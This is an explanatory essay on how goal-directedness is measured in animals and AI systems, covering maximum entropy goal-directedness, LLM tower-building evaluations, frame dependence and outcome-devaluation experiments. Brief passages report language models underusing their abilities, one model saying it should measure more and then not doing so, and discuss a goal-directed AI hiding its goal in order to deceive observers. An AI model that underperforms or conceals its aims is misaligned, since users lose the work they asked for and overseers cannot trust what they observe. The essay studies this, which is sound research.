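Entropy measures randomness. Choosing the most random behaviour at step 3 avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. Including every level of success means a clumsy mouse can still have a goal.

In symbols, the score is

*MEG = max E[Σ (log p(d | s) − log (1/n))]*.

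Here *d* is the mouse's move, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of moves it could make. The model gives the move a probability of *p*(*d* | *s*), while a random guess gives it 1/*n*. *E* is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour, Σ adds up the results if there are several decisions, and "max" means we use the model with the best result.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, which measure the score in bits, the result is

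*0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28*.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69, which is the same proportion. Other mice score as follows:

| Share of moves towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

A mouse that nearly always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that nearly always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for mice that do worse than chance. They kept the simpler version because they wanted to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

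The score does not depend on the units of value, so doubling every value or adding 5 to each leaves it unchanged. The falcon's low success rate therefore need not lower its score. Suppose the falcon turns the correct way after 9 out of 10 of the pigeon's swerves, and a correct turn leads to a catch 1 time in 9, while a wrong turn never does. Only 1 attack in 10 succeeds, but the falcon scores 0.53 bits for each swerve. It would score the same if pigeons were so slow that every correct turn led to a catch.

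Unfortunately, the marble still scores higher than the falcon, as it did when we counted course corrections instead of kills. If its goal is to be at the bottom, its 99 returns in 100 pushes give it 0.92 bits per push. One could object that physics determines which way the marble rolls, so it has only one possible move and its score would be zero. But physics presumably also determines which way the falcon's muscles pull, so we need some other reason to say that the falcon could have turned the wrong way and the marble could not. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the goal's predictions with those of a mechanical rule instead of with chance.

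### Easy goals and unknown goals

Often nobody knows what a system's goal might be. In those cases, MacDermott and colleagues try a class of utility functions and use the one that gives the highest score. They tested this on a 4-by-10 grid, where the best route runs near a cliff and the wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for each cliff square and 1 for each other square.

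One experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it. The score of an agent that always made the best moves fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 16.8 when it was three squares long. An easy goal provides less evidence, because more ways of behaving would reach it. But when the method selected the utility function, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

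They also tested agents that made some moves at random. With 10% random moves, the real goal scored only 2.4, while the best utility function the method could find scored 26.1. In the family's models, serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, which is probably why an agent that sometimes stepped towards a cliff at random fitted the real goal so badly.

Looking for the best-fitting goal doesn't solve Scheffler's problem of rival goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. If a falcon's flight affects whether it eats only by affecting whether it catches a pigeon, then its MEG for catching is at least as high as its MEG for eating. Investigators therefore don't have to follow the effects of behaviour far into the future, but they also can't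 tell from a high score alone whether an outcome is a goal or a step on the way to one.

The score is also limited to behaviour in the circumstances the agent encounters. Two almost identical agents could have scores that differ by any amount if different first moves led them to spend their time in different parts of the grid. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on what it will do in new surroundings. These bounds limit what anyone can predict from its past behaviour alone.

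### Dividing by ability

A mouse with a blocked nose might go towards the cheese only 60% of the time and score 0.03 bits, even if it wants cheese as much as any other mouse. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully an agent uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

*GD = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)*,

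where the baseline is the average result of acting at random and the ceiling is the best average result the agent's own abilities would allow.

Suppose the baseline is 20 and two agents both score 60. One has a ceiling of 70, so its goal-directedness is 40/50, or 0.8. The other has a ceiling of 100, so its goal-directedness is 40/80, or 0.5. The less capable agent is more goal-directed by this measure because it achieves a larger share of its possible improvement over chance.

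Everitt and colleagues applied the formula to large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can also choose actions described in words. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Measuring a 9-centimetre block once gives a typical error of 0.9 centimetres, and averaging nine measurements reduces this to 0.3 centimetres.

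To find the ceiling for this task, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model just to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made the same errors but always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, random actions replaced 20% of the model's own, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

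Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, taller than any block could be.

The results also show that a model can be skilled without being strongly goal-directed. GPT-4o could build towers to instructions almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models kept roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property of theirs. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its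 results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about today's models.

The method depends on an accurate ceiling. Everitt and colleagues assume that agents try harder at short tasks than at long ones. If the agent with a ceiling of 100 had also been careless in the short tests, its estimated ceiling might have been 70 and its goal-directedness score 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the method would have counted carelessness as a lack of ability. The scores also cover only the goal in the instructions. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly.

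This measure doesn't require a minimum success rate, since an agent can score 1 however rarely it succeeds. But some of the earlier cases are still a problem. Hobbes could not square the circle, so his ceiling was no higher than his baseline, and the formula would divide by zero. The marble always does as well as it can, so it would score 1. The formula measures how fully an agent uses its abilities only once we have decided that it is an agent.

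### Searching for cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern unusual cases, such as a grid with no cheese. No move there is better than any other, and a mouse that searches for cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders. They conclude that MEG is too permissive, because every mouse is equally directed at the cheese. But they also concede that every mouse would score zero. That makes the measure look too strict, because the searching mouse, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, has a goal that its score doesn't reflect.

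Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and might want it now or later. We can always add another detail to the description and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. This matters in practice, because in the cliff experiment with the enlarged goal, the best description of the agent's behaviour was narrower than its actual goal.

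Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one moves away from it. The second mouse has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that the measures will work outside simple grids, although a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to calculate.

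Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can pursue the same goal in many ways. However, the experiment used only two artificial tasks, and the failure of one kind of detector doesn't show that the settings contain no information about the task.

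In response to criticisms like these, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) judged an agent's moves by the agent's own picture of the world. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which had to reach a goal square in grids with varying numbers of walls. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps matched about 75% of the real squares at best, and usually put the goal close to its true position.

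Arghal and colleagues then looked at moves that were wrong in the real grid. On average, 57.9% of them would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This method makes Stalnaker's idea measurable, using the agent's map in place of its beliefs. A mouse that searched where it wrongly believed there was cheese could score highly.

The 57.9% result is suggestive but hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would match the map by luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one, with averages of about 87% and 82.5% across grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the goal and the agent. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps did better than the real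 grid, though this also makes it easier for a move to count as right. Changing the internal activity in a single layer of the model did not change its moves, so it is not yet clear whether the model uses the map they found.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a set of prior choices, called a reference frame. We have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which variables to use when asking whether it causes its own actions. We also need a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting to circumstances.

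They think each of these choices is somewhat arbitrary. A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can have the goal of doing so, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone never singles out one goal.

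Two people who choose the same variables and utility function should get the same MEG, so the measurements are not subjective in the sense that anyone's answer is as good as anyone else's. A train passenger's speed also depends on a frame, since the passenger is stationary relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, but two people who use the same frame should get the same speed. Physics, however, has rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency, and they leave a precise definition of a frame to later work.

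They suggest that Dennett's standard could help us choose between frames by favouring those that predict or explain the most. But we would first have to agree on what to predict. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, if we allow enough utility functions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. A frame that included those actions among the possible goals would predict the agent's behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

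### What replaces the threshold

None of these measures needs a minimum success rate, but each depends on choices that can change the result as much as moving a threshold would.

The list of candidate goals is one of these choices. In one test by Arghal and colleagues, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. These moves count as mistakes if the goal square is the only candidate goal, but as evidence of a second goal if the list includes collecting keys.

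Another choice is where to draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agent is a system that adapts to such changes. According to a passage quoted in *Discovering Agents*, the thermostat alone is not an agent by their definition, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

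The score also depends on the baseline. The mouse that went towards the cheese 80% of the time scored 0.28 bits when it could go left or right. If we also count up and down as possible moves, although the mouse never makes them and neither leads to cheese, the same behaviour scores 0.96 bits out of a maximum of 2, because random guessing among four moves predicts it less well. The kind of baseline matters even more. The marble is more goal-directed than the falcon when both are compared with chance, but it probably isn't goal-directed at all when compared with the best mechanical rule.

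Researchers can at least state these choices and check whether a result still holds when they change them. If one robot scores higher than another for every reasonable set of moves and goals, it doesn't matter which set they choose. The ranking of the falcon and the marble fails this test because it changes with the baseline.

People who have to make decisions about AI systems may still want a threshold. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a profile of an AI agent's abilities and treats a low profile as a sign that the intentional stance will predict the agent's behaviour poorly. We still have to decide what counts as low. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts systems into levels of purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context or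 over a short period. These levels serve as thresholds for managing risk, so we can decide where to draw the lines by considering the risks.

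## What tests of an agent's behaviour can show

MEG gives the same score to any two systems that would make the same moves in the same circumstances. This is a fault if such systems can have different purposes, and accounts of purpose disagree about whether they can. Dennett's standard rules this out, because attributing the same goal predicts the behaviour of both equally well. Millikan's account allows it, since a falcon's accidental double would dive at the same pigeons but not in order to catch them. If an inner representation fixes a system's goal, two systems that behave alike could also differ in purpose, because one might contain such a representation and the other might not.

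### Systems that would always behave alike

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that any two systems with the same behaviour are equally goal-directed. By "the same behaviour" he meant everything they would do in all situations at all times. He compared goals with anger. Knowing whether you are angry helps me predict whether you will punch me. But if you would act in exactly the same way whether you were angry or only pretending, knowing which was true would not help me predict punches. Shimi accepted that nobody could know everything a system would do, and that in practice people have to look inside it to predict its behaviour.

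One of Shimi's reasons was that goal-directedness matters because it affects safety, and those effects show up in behaviour. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, replied that goal-directedness was never meant to determine how safe a system is, since other things affect safety too. Shimi conceded that this argument probably failed, but he kept the claim about identical behaviour.

Ngo also doubted that the case could arise, because he could not see how to build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike but thought very differently. The exception is an infinite table that lists a response to every situation. Even a finite table soon becomes absurdly large. With ten possible inputs at each step, it would need 10²⁰ entries to cover every sequence of twenty inputs. He thought such remote cases should not shape an everyday concept, just as a rocket engineer can measure parts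 without a concept of length that works at the speed of light.

His more practical example was AlphaGo. The full program works differently from the part that plays without searching. This would be hard to tell from their play, but knowing it helps to predict what they would do in positions nobody has seen. This is a good reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't refute Shimi. If the two would choose different moves in some unseen position, their dispositions differ, so Shimi's claim doesn't apply to them.

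In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier ideas confused and defended a weaker claim. He wrote that people who talk about goal-directedness really care about a range of possible behaviours, which they need to understand better. Even a definition based on inner structure, he argued, would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways. He said he was not a behaviourist, because Dennett's approach ascribes beliefs and desires to a system, although it does so on the basis of behaviour and circumstances. Someone who thinks that the falcon and its accidental double differ in purpose could accept nearly all of this.

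A reader of the post objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of, for example to deceive. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it, though he was not sure anyone could detect the deception. His answer supports the claim about everything a system would ever do, but it is less help to someone who observes the system only briefly and may see only the behaviour that hides the goal.

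The dispute depends partly on what the concept of purpose is for. If it is used only to predict behaviour, a difference that could never affect behaviour does not matter. If it is also meant to explain behaviour, two systems might do the same things for different reasons, and no test of behaviour could reveal this. Most practical questions about purpose are easier, because different purposes would lead to different behaviour in some situation that can be tested. A cat lying by a mousehole to keep warm looks just like one waiting for a mouse, but the two would behave differently if someone turned off the hot pipe under the floor.

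### Observed behaviour and the capacity to act

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour alone is not enough to decide whether a system is an agent. They define agency as a capacity to act and behaviour as the manifestation of that capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, but would probably have won with different ones. Similarly, a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out the intended movements.

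These examples show that agency differs from a track record, but not that it differs from dispositions, because how the player would have done with other cards is a fact about the player's dispositions.

Kagan and colleagues also note that systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside. Their example is a type of artificial agent that tries to keep a wide range of actions and situations open to it. It can perform as well as an agent that maximises a reward, but its behaviour is much more varied. An observer could find this difference by recording the two agents' moves, but not from their scores alone.

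Their last example is the thermostat, which some accounts based on capacities would count as an agent. Kagan and colleagues think most people would disagree, because a thermostat merely reacts. They propose a necessary condition for agency that depends on how a system processes information, and they sort systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to the current input and have no memory.
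- **Class II** systems have internal states that carry information from the past, but they follow fixed rules.
- **Class III** systems have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity.

Only the third class can contain agents. However, the examples do not fit the scheme cleanly. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. They also describe Class I as preserving information, so that one could work out the input from the output. But from a running boiler, one can tell only that the room is colder than the setting, not by how much.

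If a system's rule changes with experience, the system will usually respond differently to the same input before and after the change, so an investigator can often test for this from outside. The requirement that the rule change with experience concerns agency in a demanding sense. A thermostat that fails it may still have the goal of keeping a room warm, in the system-property theorists' wide sense of "goal".

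### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists have a standard way to find out whether an animal's behaviour depends on its outcome. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food certainly looks as if it is pressing in order to get food. But it might press only because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. To separate these possibilities, researchers change how much the rat wants the food:

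1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets unattractive. They let the rat eat until it is full, or give it an injection that causes nausea after it has eaten them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the researchers count its presses.

The food must be withheld at the last step. If pellets still came, the rat could learn by trying them that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining what it learned earlier about the lever with its new attitude to the food. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) say in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the animal knows that pressing produces the food and can evaluate the food in light of its current needs.

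Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes its design. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food. When tested without food, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than the others.

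The second food rules out some simpler explanations. If illness had made the rats sluggish or afraid of the apparatus, it should have affected both groups. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked.

### What a success rate leaves out

A rat that presses a lever for the sake of food and a rat that presses it out of habit can get food equally often during training, and neither gets any during the test. Their success rates are therefore the same throughout, and only the change in their pressing distinguishes them.

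The test also helps distinguish between rival outcomes. Pressing a lever produces food, but it also makes a click and exercises the rat's legs, probably more reliably than it produces food. If the rat presses less when the food loses its value, the food was at least part of what kept it pressing. In principle, someone could also test the falcon by making it averse to pigeon meat and seeing whether it dived at fewer pigeons before it next caught one. The catch rate of 1 in 10 would not matter, because the comparison is between the numbers of dives.

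This comes close to a direct test of the explanation condition, which requires behaviour to occur because of what it tends to bring about. It cannot be applied to everything with a purpose, though, because nobody knows how to reduce the value that an egg has for a sperm cell, for example.

A failure to stop pressing is harder to interpret. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) discusses a version of the test by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which a rat works for sugar solution. Illness then makes the rat averse to the solution, but the researchers don't let it encounter the solution again until the test. At first it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes the solution. Once some is delivered, it avoids the solution and stops pressing.

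Butterfill thinks the rat still wants the solution because it has not yet found out that it dislikes the solution. If pressing depended only on a learned association with something the rat is now averse to, the rat should have pressed less from the start. He therefore takes the vigorous pressing as evidence of purpose, although in the standard test continued pressing is evidence of habit. The two results are compatible because Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with illness several times, so their rats probably discovered the change before the test. The test therefore has to establish both that the outcome has lost its value and that the animal knows this.

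### Habits and extended training

In 1982 Adams reported an experiment in which some rats made 100 rewarded lever presses and others made 500. After he devalued the food, the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less, but those that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still attractive. Psychologists concluded that pressing had begun as a goal-directed action and become a habit, which the lever or the surroundings triggered whether or not the rat still wanted the food.

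The test shows that the food's present value no longer controls pressing in the rats with more training, so their pressing is not "goal-directed" in the narrow sense used here. But they acquired the habit because pressing used to produce food, and on a historical account like Millikan's, their pressing may therefore still be for the sake of food.

More practice does not always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained to choose between actions with different food rewards stayed sensitive to the value of the food despite extensive training. Klossek and colleagues tested whether having a choice mattered in 42 children aged three and four. Touching each of two butterflies on a screen played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children could choose between the butterflies on every trial, while the rest saw only one butterfly at a time. Both groups watched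 about ten clips from each cartoon.

The researchers then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times in a row. In a one-minute test during which neither butterfly played a clip, the children who had been able to choose during training preferred the butterfly that had played the other cartoon. Those who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no preference, although they had learned the same two actions and seen about as many clips. Sensitivity to the outcome therefore depends on how training is organised as well as on how long it lasts.

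Adams's result has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing keys for a snack they were tired of, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues then failed in all five of their attempts to produce habits through longer training.

In one of these experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist on the same side. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students they would get no more shocks there. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. The fall was not reliably smaller in the group that had more practice.

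A second experiment used an unpleasant noise and trained 72 people for 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. Removing one earpiece reduced responses on that side by 79%, while responses on the other side rose by 1%. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to the change than the group with 48 trials. A third experiment compared 32 and 160 repetitions in a task with imaginary coins, some of which then lost their value. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's task. None of the five found that longer training made people less sensitive.

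Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried again with 107 students, of whom 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. They used money instead of snacks as rewards, and devalued one reward by making it cost the participants money. Longer training again made no difference, and most people in both groups adjusted their responses. In another kind of test, researchers change the rules so that an action that used to earn a reward now prevents it. This hasn't solved the problem either, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025).

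People may still have habits despite these failures. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which the same people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly and according to their goals when they had more time. The time people have to think can therefore affect whether the test detects a habit, and a comparison class has to specify it too.

### How large a drop must be

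Researchers usually compare the fall in responses for the devalued outcome with the fall for one that is still valuable, and ask whether chance could easily explain the difference. This statistical standard does not set a minimum amount of purpose. With enough rats, a difference of 2% could be statistically significant, and with very few, a difference of 40% might not be.

An average also hides differences between individuals. If average pressing falls by 50%, every rat may have halved its pressing, or half the rats may have stopped while the others carried on. In de Wit and colleagues' experiment with shocks, the average fall was 74% but the standard deviation was 39%, so people varied widely. Each person had only three test trials with each signal, too few to measure any one person's sensitivity precisely.

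Even an accurately measured drop in one person's key-pressing has more than one possible explanation. Suppose someone presses a key only to get crisps, and presses in proportion to how much they want them. If eating a bowlful reduces the crisps' appeal by 30%, pressing falls by 30%. Now suppose that half of another person's pressing is habitual and the other half is proportional to how much they want the crisps. If the bowlful reduces the crisps' appeal by 60% for this person, their pressing also falls by 30%. To tell the two cases apart, one has to measure how much the crisps' appeal fell for each person.

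Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that weak devaluation has misled researchers in just this way. When teams led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera each tried to repeat Tricomi's experiment, most participants kept responding for the devalued snack even after only one day of training. Both teams suggested that the task created habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these participants still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later, trying to do well in the experiment or relieving their boredom.

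The evidence favours this explanation. In the new experiment, which used losing money instead of being full, far fewer people seemed to act out of habit, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In a new analysis of the two earlier data sets, apparent habits were also more common among people for whom the snack had lost less of its appeal. That analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the new experiment.

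Pressing does not become goal-directed at any particular size of drop. Dickinson noted that some pressing remained after devaluation in the early experiments, and speculated that this part was habitual. A rat can press partly for food and partly from habit, and the size of the drop helps to estimate the proportions. Unlike a success rate, the size of the drop ranks the clear cases correctly. A complete stop is strong evidence that the animal was working for the food, and if an animal knows the food has lost its value but presses as much as before, that is strong evidence that it was not.

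### Behaviour that can be mistaken

Devaluation experiments test for purpose by how behaviour changes, whereas Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, look at how it can go wrong. They propose that goal-directed activity always has a standard of correctness, by which it can be too early or too late, too weak or too strong, or aimed at the wrong thing. They do not think this requires consciousness or intention.

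Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. A cut exposes collagen, a protein in the wall of the blood vessel, and a short sequence of amino acids on the collagen activates the cells that start a clot. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker because it indicates an injury without being one. Fatty deposits in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no injury. The resulting clot may block the artery, and Hill and colleagues count it as a mistake.

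Animals also respond to markers. In experiments with dummies, toads approached rectangles that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, even though there was no food. Other species exploit such responses, such as the Venus flytrap, which attracts flies with a food-like odour.

This proposal accounts well for failure. A falcon that dives at a wooden decoy has made a mistake, and it would be just as mistaken if there were a hundred decoys for every pigeon. A marble that goes over the rim after a hard push has not made a mistake. This difference doesn't depend on how often either succeeds.

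It is hard to say what makes something a mistake. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a version of this problem for Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. If its goal is whatever its organised activity brings about, then it seems to have the goal of destroying the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the attack is misdirected because the markers on the body's cells are indistinguishable from those on an infection.

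This is surely the right description, but it assumes we already know the goal. Approaching a rectangle is a mistake if the toad's goal is to eat worms, but not if its goal is to approach anything long that moves lengthwise. The toad would behave the same way in either case. Hill and colleagues choose between such descriptions by asking what effective action requires, starting with goals like nutrition that keep an organism alive. This method works for toads and blood but not for missiles, which have no needs.

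Researchers can sometimes find a standard inside the animal. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating their fathers, practising thousands of times. In recordings, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt is closer to the father's song. So the bird's brain evaluates the song before it has attracted any female, and a researcher can detect this without knowing how often the song will succeed. Hill and colleagues suspect that nest-building involves a similar standard, since female zebra finches modify what the males have built, but nobody has tested this idea yet.

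Some questions of degree remain even when there is a standard of correctness. A song can be slightly off and a clot slightly too large, so the line between correct and mistaken behaviour may be vague. But behaviour can fall far short of a standard and still be subject to it, so a low success rate is no reason to deny that the behaviour has a goal.

### Thresholds for decisions

Tests like these give evidence about purpose, and people often have to act before the evidence is conclusive. They then need a threshold for how probable a purpose must be, which they can calculate from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a behaviour has a certain purpose, *F* the cost of attributing the purpose falsely, and *M* the cost of missing it. If correct decisions cost nothing, attributing the purpose has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not attributing it has an expected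 cost of *p* × *M*. Attributing it is cheaper when

*p > F / (F + M)*.

Suppose a falcon is circling over a pigeon loft and the owner has to decide whether it is hunting. Closing the loft when the falcon is not hunting means a loss of 1, and leaving it open when the falcon is hunting means a loss of 9. The owner should therefore close the loft if the probability that the falcon is hunting exceeds 0.1. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 from closing the loft and 2.7 from leaving it open.

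An official has to decide whether to remove the same falcon from the area for good. Removing a harmless bird is a loss of 9 and leaving a hunting one is a loss of 1, so the official should remove the falcon only if the probability that it is hunting is above 9/10. At a probability of 0.3, removing it has an expected loss of 6.3 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.3. The owner should therefore treat the falcon as hunting and the official should not, even if they agree completely about the evidence.

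The size of a drop in a devaluation test can enter the calculation as evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain rat presses for the sake of food. Suppose also that pressing falls by at least half in 80% of rats that press for food and in 10% of rats that do not. If this rat's pressing falls by that much, the probability that it was pressing for food rises to

*(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67*.

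This is enough for a decision with a threshold of 0.1, but not for one with a threshold of 0.9.

These thresholds follow from the costs, so they are not arbitrary, but they cannot be part of what purpose is. If they were, the falcon would be hunting relative to the owner's threshold but not the official's, and a rise in the price of pigeons could be enough to make it start hunting.

The calculation also requires an initial probability, and people who define purpose differently may disagree about it even when they know all the facts. If the bird over the loft were the falcon's accidental double, someone who accepted Dennett's standard would be nearly certain that it was hunting, while a follower of Millikan would say that it had no purpose. Both could use the same formula with the same losses, and both should advise the owner to close the loft, because the double would kill just as many pigeons.
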